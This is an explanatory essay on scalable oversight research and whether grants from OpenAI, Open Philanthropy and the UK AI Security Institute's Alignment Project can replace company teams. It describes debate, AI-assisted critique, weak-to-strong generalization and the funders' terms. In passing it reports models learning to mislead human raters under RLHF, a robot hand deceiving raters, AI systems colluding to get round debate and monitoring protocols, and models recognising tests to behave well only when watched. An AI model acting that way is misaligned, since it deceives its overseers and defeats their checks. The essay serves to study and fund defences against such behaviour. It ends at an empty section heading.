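# Can outside grants replace AI companies' own teams in scalable oversight research?

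## What scalable oversight research is and what it needs

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the goal as reliable supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that still works once models reach broadly human-level performance. AI companies do this research in their own teams, on their own models. Universities and nonprofits also do it, some with grants from OpenAI, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and from a UK-led coalition. Whether such grants could make up for the loss of a company team depends on what the work involves and what researchers need in order to do it.

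In OpenAI's standard example of the problem, a model far more capable than people writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and nobody can reliably say whether it is safe to run. The example appears in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI's announcement of one of those grant programmes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the same company, adds that people could not judge whether the code did what the user wanted, or whether the model answered questions about it honestly. Reviewers could run tests, but these would catch only the failures somebody had thought to check for.

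### Why human ratings stop being enough

The usual way to make a language model behave well is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks it into three steps. People rate or compare samples of the model's output. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. The first model then learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This process measures whether raters approved of similar answers, not whether an answer is correct, so it can reward wrong answers when raters make mistakes.

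Some of the mistakes happen because raters get tired or see only part of the scene. Casper and colleagues cite a robotic hand that was being trained to grasp an object but learned instead to place itself in the raters' line of sight, which looked to them like grasping. More time or a second camera would help with such mistakes. Casper and colleagues class two other problems as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. One is that people judge difficult work badly even with complete information and plenty of time. The other is that a confident wrong answer can persuade people, so training rewards the model for misleading them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, where a standard RLHF procedure made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks.

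Better models do not solve this problem. According to the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the difficulty of tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not increase as AI progresses. As models become more capable, raters can therefore reliably evaluate a smaller share of their work.

### The main methods

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, sort proposals for scalable oversight into decomposition, feedback from AI models, and debate. They treat weak-to-strong generalization as a separate but related problem. Others use the term more loosely. For example, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents weak-to-strong work as a proxy for scalable oversight.

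In **debate**, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a zero-sum game. Both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements before the judge picks a winner. Training rewards each debater only for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues considered an empirical question.

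One of their examples, counting the prime numbers below some enormous number, shows the appeal. No judge could count them, but a debater who gives a false total must also give a false count for either the lower or the upper half of the range, and the opponent can point to the half that is wrong. The debater then has to split that half in turn. For a hundred-digit number, about 330 such halvings leave a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. In complexity theory, a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, calculations that stay feasible as problems grow) can solve problems in the class P alone and can check proposed answers to problems in the larger class NP. With perfect debaters and polynomially many turns, the same judge can settle anything in PSPACE, which contains all problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues offered this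 only as an analogy. Human judges are not algorithms, and real models do not play perfectly.

**AI-assisted critique** is simpler. One model writes an answer, the same model or another one describes the answer's flaws, and a person uses that critique when rating the answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to critique summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. In one of their examples, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the kingdom is in a video game. A hurried rater could easily miss that error but could confirm it quickly once it was pointed out. The method works only if checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. It also fails if a model can detect that an answer is bad but leaves the reason out of its critique.

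**Task decomposition** breaks a question that is too hard for anyone to judge as a whole into parts that people can judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a person splits a question into subquestions, copies of an AI model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model is then trained to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a slightly better assistant for the next round, when the person can take on slightly harder questions. How far this method can go depends on how many real tasks can be divided this way. A security review of a large network might be one, but it is less obvious that a judgement about economic policy can be split into parts.

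**Weak-to-strong generalization** research studies how far a stronger model can surpass a weak supervisor, whereas the first three methods try to improve the supervisor. Burns and colleagues use a small model in place of the human. They train it on correct labels, have it label new examples, and then train a large model on those labels, including the mistakes. They hope the large model already has the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, so that the labels need only draw it out. They use a separate copy of the large model, trained on correct labels, as the ceiling.

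The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model scores 60, the large model scores 72 after training on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is 80. The large model gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 means the bad labels didn't lower its score.

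PGR is hard to interpret when the two models' scores are close. If they score 78 and 80, a single point moves PGR by 0.5. Measuring the ceiling also requires correct answers, which exist only for tasks that people can already check, while the research aims to learn about tasks that they cannot. Burns and colleagues also worry that human-level ability may be easier to draw out than superhuman ability, because large models are trained on a great deal of text by competent humans.

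### What the research needs

Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic project, that researchers are the bottleneck, because the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Computing power can now do some of this work. The project's AI agents worked on weak-to-strong training at a cost of about $22 per agent-hour, including the computing for their experiments. This suits problems with a clear score such as PGR, but vaguer problems, which are a large part of the field, still need people.

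Human judges are a separate expense. Bowman and colleagues used sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts only mark the result at the end. This can be cheap. Their first experiment had ten hired participants and 100 questions for each of two tasks, and it used existing answer keys instead of experts. Training on human verdicts at scale would cost far more, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the judge's decisions. Whether a weaker AI can replace the human judge is unsettled, so a funder should budget for human judges for now. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) has mixed results for AI judges, while *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is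 more favourable.

Scalable oversight research also needs access to models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. These levels were written for outside evaluators, but they also apply to oversight research. The table adds control over a company's own training, which goes beyond access to a finished model.

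| Access | What a researcher can do | Oversight work it permits |
|---|---|---|
| API, or black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Debates and critiques by prompting; sandwiching by chat |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each output word | Finer measures of a model's confidence |
| White-box | Read weights and activations, and retrain the model | Training debaters and critics; weak-to-strong experiments; study of what a model represents internally |
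| Control of company training | Change the data, rewards or procedure behind the company's next model | Tests of a method under production conditions |

A company can let outsiders retrain a model without seeing its weights by offering fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) through an API. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) therefore puts retraining in its own category. Anyone can have white-box access to an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for download, but outsiders lack that access to companies' closed models.

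A single method can fall into several rows. Researchers can approximate debate with only API access, by prompting a model to argue each side. But the full protocol, as Bowman and colleagues point out, needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other, so researchers must be able to train the model. Of the 19 alignment papers in Bucknall and Trager's survey, 11 used models that the researchers' own organisations had built, 8 used open-source models, and none relied on an API alone. Almost three-quarters involved fine-tuning. The sample began with publications from AI companies and two other safety research groups, and it stopped in April 2023, so it probably overstates the role of in-house models, but it is still a reason not to equate API credits with research access.

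Researchers also need information about the models they study. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who explained a model's behaviour on the assumption that it had gone through RLHF. The author learned after publication that it had not, so the explanation no longer held. An employee of the model's developer could have checked this with a colleague.

What researchers need also depends on whether they are using AI or studying it, a distinction made by a commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026. To speed up their own coding and analysis, outsiders mainly need the best available model at an affordable price. Studying the model itself requires fine-tuning it and seeing its internals, which is a more sensitive request for the company.

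Burns and colleagues say that weak-to-strong experiments need neither a state-of-the-art model nor human participants, so a university can run them on a pair of small open-weight models. But funding alone does not give outside researchers control over a company's training. Anthropic later tried one method from such experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training infrastructure. An outside group with the same idea would have had to persuade the company to run that test.

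### Substitutes and complements

Economists have argued for decades about a similar question in government research funding. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) calls public research spending a complement when it stimulates private spending and a substitute when it displaces private spending. For scalable oversight, the concern is research results rather than budgets. Outside work is a substitute for a company team if it produces what the team's lost work would have produced, and a complement if it is worth more when such a team exists.

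David and colleagues reviewed 35 years of evidence and found it ambivalent. They advised against a broad generalization and thought it more useful to identify the circumstances in which substitution predominates. The same advice fits here because different kinds of scalable oversight research need very different inputs. Proving a theorem about debate requires no model, so a university mathematician can do it as well as one at OpenAI. Sandwiching by chat requires an API and some paid participants. Research on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models is harder to do outside the companies, and seven of the twelve researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed mentioned abilities of this kind. A trial in a company's training process requires that company's participation.

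A single project can be partly a substitute for company work and partly a complement to it. Suppose an academic group uses open-weight models to find a better way to train on weak labels. A company team might have found the same thing, and to that extent the grant has replaced the team. But somebody still has to try the method on a frontier model, fit it to the company's existing training and argue for its adoption. If the people who would have done that have left, the method may be published but never used. More grants can offset the loss of a company team where outside work is a substitute, but a grant for complementary work achieves less once the team is gone.

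## What the three funding programmes offered and paid for

Between 2023 and 2026, university researchers could seek funding for oversight research from OpenAI, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) or the Alignment Project, a coalition led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Each funder listed scalable oversight, or something close to it, among many other AI safety problems, so only part of the money went to the kind of research that a company oversight team does. The size of that part depends on what the funders asked for and whom they chose.

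### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI announced the Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023 to draw outsiders into the work of its in-house Superalignment project, which aimed to steer AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI funded the $10 million programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, but didn't announce how much each contributed. A commenter on Yadav's forum post about the grants wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations, which would put OpenAI's share at $5 million or less. The commenter cited no source.

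Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply to OpenAI for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to the students so that they, rather than their universities, could decide how to use it. Students with larger needs could apply for an ordinary grant instead. Applicants did not need previous experience in alignment. OpenAI set a deadline of 18 February 2024 and promised to answer within four weeks of it.

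Grantees had few obligations. They had to send OpenAI a brief email every quarter, and it expected them to publish their results or otherwise make them public when the grant ended. OpenAI also offered them a Slack workspace with its own researchers and others in the field, and it planned office hours with its staff. This access could be very useful to academics, who could ask how OpenAI had trained a particular model. But it depended on alignment researchers at OpenAI having time to answer, and the company dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, three months after the deadline.

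The first three research directions OpenAI listed were weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight. Under scalable oversight, it asked how AI systems could help people evaluate other AI systems' outputs on complex tasks, which is the aim of AI-assisted critique. OpenAI designed the grants to complement its own team, and the directions followed that team's agenda. Collin Burns and Pavel Izmailov, listed first and second on the weak-to-strong paper OpenAI published that same month, also contributed to the grant announcement. An outside group that took up weak-to-strong generalization was therefore extending research the company had just begun, and could ask the people who began it questions.

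Oversight was prominent in the call, but we can't infer its share of the awards from that. OpenAI also invited proposals on interpretability, a large field with many academic researchers, and on honesty, resistance to adversarial inputs, tests of model behaviour, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

OpenAI received about 2,700 proposals and made 50 awards. If those awards used up the whole $10 million, the average was $200,000, a tenth of the maximum. At most two recipients can have received the $2 million maximum, because three such grants would have left $4 million for the other 47, or about $85,000 each, which is below the $100,000 minimum. Most of the funded projects must therefore have been small.

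Chien-Ju Ho, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, received $133,000 from OpenAI. WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* does not mention the Fast Grants, but the amount and subject both fit. Ho's project is about how and when weak human supervision can improve a strong model. The university compares this to chess, where a lower-rated player may learn more from someone slightly better than from a world champion, because the champion's games rarely reach positions the weaker player will face. Similarly, the best available supervisor for a model might not always be the most useful one. Burns and colleagues had used a small model in place of the human supervisor, so a project about human supervision addresses a gap in their experiments. A professor with one or two students can also make progress on this kind of question.

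### Open Philanthropy's two calls

Open Philanthropy had already funded related work through an earlier call for projects on deep learning systems that could help with AI alignment. It recommended $15,700,072 in total and lists 23 recipients, all at universities or nonprofit research institutes. It sorts them by research direction: eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on techniques for enhancing human feedback, five on interpretability, two on measuring and forecasting risks, and one on something else.

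The human feedback group is the closest to scalable oversight. It includes Samuel Bowman of New York University, whose sandwiching experiments are among the best-known work in the field, along with Yoav Artzi (Cornell), Greg Durrett (Texas), Faramarz Fekri (Georgia Tech), Daniel Kang (Illinois), Mohit Iyyer (Massachusetts) and Victor Veitch (Chicago). An equal split among the 23 would give about $683,000 each, or $4.8 million for these seven. This is a rough estimate at best, because Open Philanthropy does not present the list as complete and grants for computing-heavy projects may have been much larger than the rest. The heading is also broader than scalable oversight, since a better way of collecting ordinary ratings would enhance human feedback too. Some of the work on honest AI may also be relevant to oversight, because a supervisor who can tell when a model is lying has less to check.

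The next call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), was much larger. The funder planned to spend about $40 million in five months, and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Open Philanthropy had funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in all of 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Open Philanthropy is also the main funder of Transformer, an AI news publication.) However, the $40 million was planned spending and covered a wide range of subjects.

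Open Philanthropy divided those subjects into 21 areas, none of which was specifically for scalable oversight. It starred eight areas that it was especially eager to fund, put a dagger next to three for which it would set a high bar, and left ten unmarked. It encouraged applicants who were considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally to choose a starred one.

Open Philanthropy listed debate under control evaluations, a starred area. A control evaluation tests whether the arrangements for constraining and monitoring AI systems still work when the systems try to get round them, for instance by colluding with each other. Open Philanthropy wanted more of these tests, especially for debate and similar protocols. Collusion would undermine debate because two copies of a model that overlook each other's false statements give the judge no help. A grant in this area would pay for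 attempts to break a debate protocol, which is useful to people developing debate but is different work from training better debaters.

"Reward hacking of human oversight" had no star. This area covered models misleading their raters, a problem Wen, Zhong and colleagues had observed in RLHF. Open Philanthropy asked under what conditions this happens in practice and how much harm it does. Answering these questions about how supervision fails would not by itself produce a better method of supervision. A researcher who wanted to develop task decomposition, or to train models to write more useful critiques, would have had to fit the proposal under one of these headings or apply outside the list. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some research outside its 21 areas but gave priority to proposals within them.

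Oversight was therefore less visible in 2025 than in the earlier call, where nearly a third of the named recipients worked on human feedback. Open Philanthropy may still have considered it important, since it said that the list leaned towards areas its grant evaluators knew well and was not a ranking of importance. It may have preferred testing because it expected some oversight protocols to fail once AI systems could collude without detection, or could tell a test from a real opportunity to misbehave. That expectation is a good reason to pay for attempts to break existing protocols before paying to refine them.

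Open Philanthropy's terms suited a wider range of applicants than OpenAI's did. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy expected to answer within two weeks. It aimed to decide on a full proposal about two months after receiving it. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. A researcher who already had a salary could request a small grant just for expenses, such as API use, rented computing or the services of companies that supply human data. These companies can provide the paid judges needed for experiments on debate and sandwiching. A grant for a single project, including salaries, would typically cover six months to two years.

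Open Philanthropy would also fund more than individual projects. New professors could apply for start-up funding for a lab, existing nonprofits could ask for general support, and founders could propose a new research organisation or a new team inside an existing one. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for this last group of proposals and checked them more closely. These grants come closest to replacing a company team, since a team that works together for years can take on research that no single professor's project would cover.

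Open Philanthropy limited indirect costs, which universities charge for buildings and administration, to 10% of direct costs, a condition many universities dislike. On a project with $500,000 in direct costs, the university could add at most $50,000. The cap leaves more of each dollar for research, but a university that normally charges more has to cover the difference or turn the grant down. Open Philanthropy was willing to consider paying the money as a gift if the university waived indirect costs on gifts.

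### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. The government press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, put the fund at over £15 million. The first backers included public bodies in the UK and Canada, the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), and private funders such as Schmidt Sciences, another of Eric Schmidt's philanthropies.

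By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several other private funders had joined, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which was nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the fund. At the average award size, OpenAI's contribution would pay for about twelve of the first 60 projects.

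OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explained the gift as a division of labour. It argued that companies like OpenAI are uniquely placed to do research that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing, but have no comparative advantage in many other useful kinds of research. OpenAI also wanted someone to work on ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods did not scale. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the support complements the company's internal alignment work. OpenAI thus did not present the grant as a replacement for in-house research, but this is weak evidence about the grant's actual effect, since a company that had cut its own research would have little reason to describe its donations as a substitute.

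OpenAI also said that its money did not influence the selection process and only allowed the fund to pay for more projects that reviewers had already vetted. However, under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria, so membership of the coalition can bring some influence.

#### What the institute wanted

The programme's two broad aims were to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them. The institute turned these aims into a list of research questions for applicants, sorted by academic discipline, from complexity theory to cognitive science.

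Scalable oversight was much more prominent on this list than in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. Many of the alignment questions concerned oversight and debate, partly because the institute's own researchers had worked on them most. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, is the first author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate. The institute told applicants that the level of detail on a subject did not reflect its importance, and that it hoped to describe other areas as fully later.

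Researchers have proposed several newer versions of the debate protocol since 2018, but the institute considered all of them insufficient in some way. In the section on complexity theory, it asked outside theorists to improve them and to work out when honesty is a debater's best strategy, when no protocol can make it so, and how large the judge's errors can become. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University and one of the programme's advisers, told UK AISI that she supports its efforts to produce alignment protocols with provable guarantees.

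#### How it chose

Selection had two stages. Applicants first sent an expression of interest with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. UK AISI judged these on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and the team's capacity to deliver, and a proposal had to pass on all five. Actionability included explaining how the findings would reach people who could use them and considering what industry or regulators need. OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had also asked for a clear plan, but UK AISI formally assessed how the findings would reach users.

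UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. It assigned each shortlisted team a research sponsor from its own staff, who spent several weeks helping to improve the proposal. A separate panel assessed the revised proposals because, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a sponsor who had helped to write a proposal might argue for it. Sixty projects from eight countries received funding. The first stage, in which applicants had a page or two of text to persuade the institute's researchers, was harder to pass, with about one in eight applications shortlisted and about three in five of those funded.

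#### What grantees received and owed

Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, with some room for larger ones. The recommended length was six to 24 months, or four to six months for projects that the institute paid for directly. This is short for university research, where a doctorate takes about four years. The fund could support PhD students while they worked on a project, but it would not pay for a whole PhD, and a student without an employment contract could not lead an application. The institute wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing. At a webinar in August 2025, applicants objected that they would first have to recruit people, and the institute replied that they could build hiring time into their plans.

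The Alignment Project supervised its grantees far more closely than OpenAI had planned to. It paid monthly in arrears, after reports on agreed milestones, so a university or nonprofit usually had to spend its own money first. Grantees typically also had a monthly call with the research sponsor, and they had to submit a final report. If a project could not be completed, the funders could stop payment or ask for part of the money back. If the lead researcher moved to another university, the agreement ended. Grantees kept the intellectual property but gave the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it and to let others use it. Restrictions on publication depended on the funder and the project, whereas OpenAI had expected all its grantees to make their results public.

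In return the programme covered all eligible costs, including salaries and overheads. It also offered two kinds of help beyond cash, the first of which was computing. At the launch AWS promised up to £5 million in cloud credits, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* also mentions API credits. With these credits, an academic group can train debaters or run weak-to-strong experiments on open-weight models that its university could not afford to run.

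Grantees could also discuss their work with the institute's scientists and get advice throughout a project. The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of what these people learned at the companies can therefore reach grantees, although a former employee's knowledge of a company's systems goes out of date.

Nonprofits and universities received grants, while for-profit companies could receive venture capital in exchange for equity. Venture investors will favour oversight methods that a company can sell. They might fund a cheaper way to check AI-written code, but probably not a proof about debate.

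#### Who received the money

UK AISI has described three of the 60 projects in some detail, and the one nearest to scalable oversight comes from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio is also on the programme's advisory board, and the institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives anyone. Another part tracks where information from the web came from and how far to trust it. This division between proposing and checking resembles AI-assisted critique, but LawZero wants to build a new kind of system that is safe by design,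 whereas critique is a way to supervise the models that companies already have.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules so that self-interested parties behave as the designer wants. Their project models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time, and what designers could achieve by making a system remember some things and deliberately forget others. It does not address debate, but the results might carry over, because debate is also a mechanism, with rules that are supposed to make honesty the winning strategy.

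Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's work at Stanford is less closely related to oversight. They study optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Current optimisers can produce strong models, but nobody can predict well which of many possible solutions they will reach. Their alternative optimiser follows a known probability distribution, and the project will test it at a larger scale, including whether it can steer training away from misaligned solutions.

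Recipients have announced other awards themselves. At the ELLIS Institute, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping have two years of funding for five full-time researchers, or ten researcher-years. They study whether models can tell when somebody is testing them. This matters for oversight because a model that recognises a test can behave well only while people are watching, but they are studying models rather than ways to supervise them. Four projects in Canada also received money. Amii (2026) reports one-year awards of $165,000 each (presumably in Canadian dollars) to Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, with an option to extend for another year. Kong is testing a statistical method for correcting a model's bad behaviour while it is still learning. Jiang is adapting statistical tools for rare events to failures too rare for ordinary testing to find.

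Of these six projects, only LawZero's contains something like an oversight method. The six aren't a representative sample, so they can't tell us what share of the money went to oversight. UK AISI picked three of them to show the range of its portfolio, and the other three come from institutes announcing their own staff's success. The share could be much higher than a sixth, since the round included 54 more projects and many of UK AISI's research questions concerned debate. The six do show that UK AISI was willing to fund work far from its own speciality.

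### Average awards and acceptance rates

Amounts in pounds are converted to dollars below at the rate in OpenAI's announcement, about $1.34 to the pound. A dash means the number is not in the funder's own announcement.

| Programme | Money | Awards | Average award | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants | $10M | 50 | $200,000 | 1.9% |
| Open Philanthropy, deep-learning call | $15.7M | 23 named | up to $683,000 | – |
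| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | about $40M planned | – | – | – |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27M ($36M) | 60 | £450,000 ($600,000) | about 7.5% |

The Alignment Project's average is the least certain of the three. In February 2026 UK AISI described the £27 million as the total available and expected to open a second round that summer, which suggests some of it was still unspent. UK AISI later wrote that the first round had awarded over £27 million and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. The total may also include the AWS credits. If it includes all £5 million of them, the average cash grant falls to about £367,000.

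Even so, the typical Alignment Project grant was probably more than twice the size of the typical Fast Grant. A $200,000 grant might support a student or postdoc and some computing for a year or two, which is enough for a weak-to-strong experiment on small models. A professor with $600,000 can hire several people, or pay for human judges in a debate study large enough to produce a clear result.

The low acceptance rates show that money limited these programmes more than interest did, but not how many good projects went unfunded. OpenAI asked for short applications and encouraged people who had never worked on alignment, so many of its 2,700 proposals may have been quick attempts. UK AISI's figures are a little more informative, because its staff worked on 101 proposals in depth and the panel still turned down 41 of them. Some of those may have failed on quality and others for lack of funds.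 OpenAI said its gift would pay for more projects that had already passed review, which suggests that at least some good proposals were waiting for money.

The awards also overlap, so adding them up would overstate how many separate projects and people the funders supported. Ganguli, for instance, is on Open Philanthropy's list, under interpretability, and is also an Alignment Project recipient. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) had grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. It examines adding alignment-related material partway through a model's training, a technique on which OpenAI and Anthropic have also published research. A second grant may well help a researcher do more or better work, but it doesn't add another researcher to the field.

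## Four views on whether grants can replace company teams

None of the three funders described its grants as a replacement for a company team when it announced them. The suspicion that OpenAI used its grants this way comes mainly from the order of events. OpenAI launched the Fast Grants, dissolved its Superalignment team five months later, and then gave money to the Alignment Project in 2026. It could have had several motives for doing so, and the people involved have mostly argued about who can do the work rather than OpenAI's motives.

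People hold four main views on whether grants can replace company teams: outsiders can do much of the work, grants complement company teams, grants cannot make up for lost teams, and the work is better done outside companies. Some hold more than one. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined UK AISI, has given arguments for three.

### Outsiders can do much of the work

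OpenAI made the most optimistic claim when it launched the Superalignment Fast Grants. It wrote that "new researchers could make enormous contributions" because the field was young, with many tractable problems and "lots of low-hanging fruit". This is easier to believe of a young field because newcomers to a mature subject spend years learning what others have already tried, and OpenAI's weak-to-strong research had only just begun.

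Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team together and knew it best, are both listed as contributors to the announcement. They therefore supported its very hopeful claim that newcomers could achieve a great deal. However, OpenAI still had the team at the time, and they did not claim that newcomers could continue the work alone.

UK AISI's alignment team made a more detailed case in its May 2025 research agenda. The team takes a proposal such as debate and sketches a safety case for it, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. A developer who relied on debate would have to defend four claims: training has taught the models to play the debate game well, the game rewards correct answers when it is played well, the models will behave similarly in use, and being right most of the time is safe enough. The team uses the sketch to find gaps in this argument. UK AISI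 then tries to restate each gap as a problem in an existing field and to pay specialists in that field to work on it.

One of the gaps is the obfuscated arguments problem, which undermines the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that Beth Barnes found it at OpenAI when she had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say the argument probably had a flaw, but the opponent would reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it. In complexity theory terms, the dishonest side can build in polynomial time an argument that the honest side would need exponential time to refute.

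UK AISI's researchers were developing a new protocol, prover-estimator debate, to get round this problem. Their agenda includes specific questions about it, such as whether they can relax their proof's requirement that one debater estimate probabilities accurately. Researchers can prove such theorems without an AI model, and even Barnes's experiments, which she ran at a company, used human debaters.

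UK AISI called most of these questions "parallelizable and modular". A researcher can understand one without knowing the whole safety case, and can work on it without waiting for someone else's answer. The institute thought existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment. If so, dozens of separate grants are a sensible way to fund the research.

Other disciplines can help with other gaps. Game theorists can study which strategies two debaters will settle on, and cognitive scientists can study how human judges make mistakes and how to pose questions so that they make fewer. UK AISI argues that progress "won't come from one discipline alone". In its call for proposals, UK AISI also said it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrates.

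Some gaps are harder to hand to outside researchers. A commenter on the agenda pointed to systematic human error, where judges are reliably wrong about certain questions, and argued that a sufficiently detailed account of such errors becomes as big as the entire alignment problem, which is too hard to formalise first and apply later. A member of the team replied that a protocol could assume judges are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions, and report uncertainty whenever the choice of that fraction could change the answer. A mathematician can work on this narrower problem, although it still involves a big assumption about people. UK AISI also accepts that theoretical protocols are not useful until someone finds an efficient way to run them.

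When Irving left Google DeepMind in 2023, he still thought that most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside a company. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls this "a bad take". One of his arguments is that nobody yet has a superintelligent model to experiment on. Companies get as close as they can by studying their newest models, while other researchers can design small experiments around a problem they expect to appear later, or describe it mathematically. Irving says that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, so experiments on them reveal little about how a debate of a hundred turns would go. If he is right, lacking frontier models hinders outside researchers less than one might expect. He has an interest in this conclusion, since he was about to start a research nonprofit, but he also knows from working at two companies what he was giving up.

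### Grants complement company teams

OpenAI described a smaller role for outsiders in February 2026, when it explained its gift to the Alignment Project. It wrote that responsible development requires a lot of safety work "tightly integrated with model building and deployment", which naturally falls to company staff. It wanted outsiders to do "uncorrelated" work instead. If all the companies use similar methods, those methods may all fail for the same reason, so it helps to have other people start from different assumptions. Mia Glaese, the OpenAI vice-president, made a similar point in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, saying that no single organisation will solve the hardest problems by working in isolation.

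Some people outside the companies agree with part of this. Irving thinks research goes most smoothly inside a company if it needs full-scale reinforcement learning or full white-box access to the most capable models. In 2026 he and others from UK AISI joined with the research group Timaeus to start a nonprofit, Resolution, which also accepts that people with close access to frontier models are best placed to tackle some problems.

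Irving told 80,000 Hours how he hopes companies will use Resolution's results. His researchers might show, in a proof or a small experiment, that one oversight algorithm hits an obstacle and another avoids it. A company would then try to reproduce the better algorithm in its own training system, much of which outsiders cannot see, and make the fine adjustments itself. This kind of outside research therefore loses value if the company's own team is gone.

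That is a stronger claim than OpenAI's. OpenAI called outside approaches "complementary", meaning that they differ from its own, but two groups can work on different things without making each other more productive. LawZero's Scientist AI, for instance, might be just as valuable if OpenAI had no alignment staff, because LawZero is designing a different kind of system. Even if OpenAI is right about who should do what, we still don't know how much its grants depend on its own researchers.

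Critics can also cite OpenAI's own statement that independent researchers often find it difficult to do work that depends on frontier models. The grants are an addition as long as the company does that work itself, but if it stops, its statement implies that grantees will struggle to take over. OpenAI would presumably deny that it has stopped, since it said that it invests heavily in alignment research.

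### Grants cannot make up for lost teams

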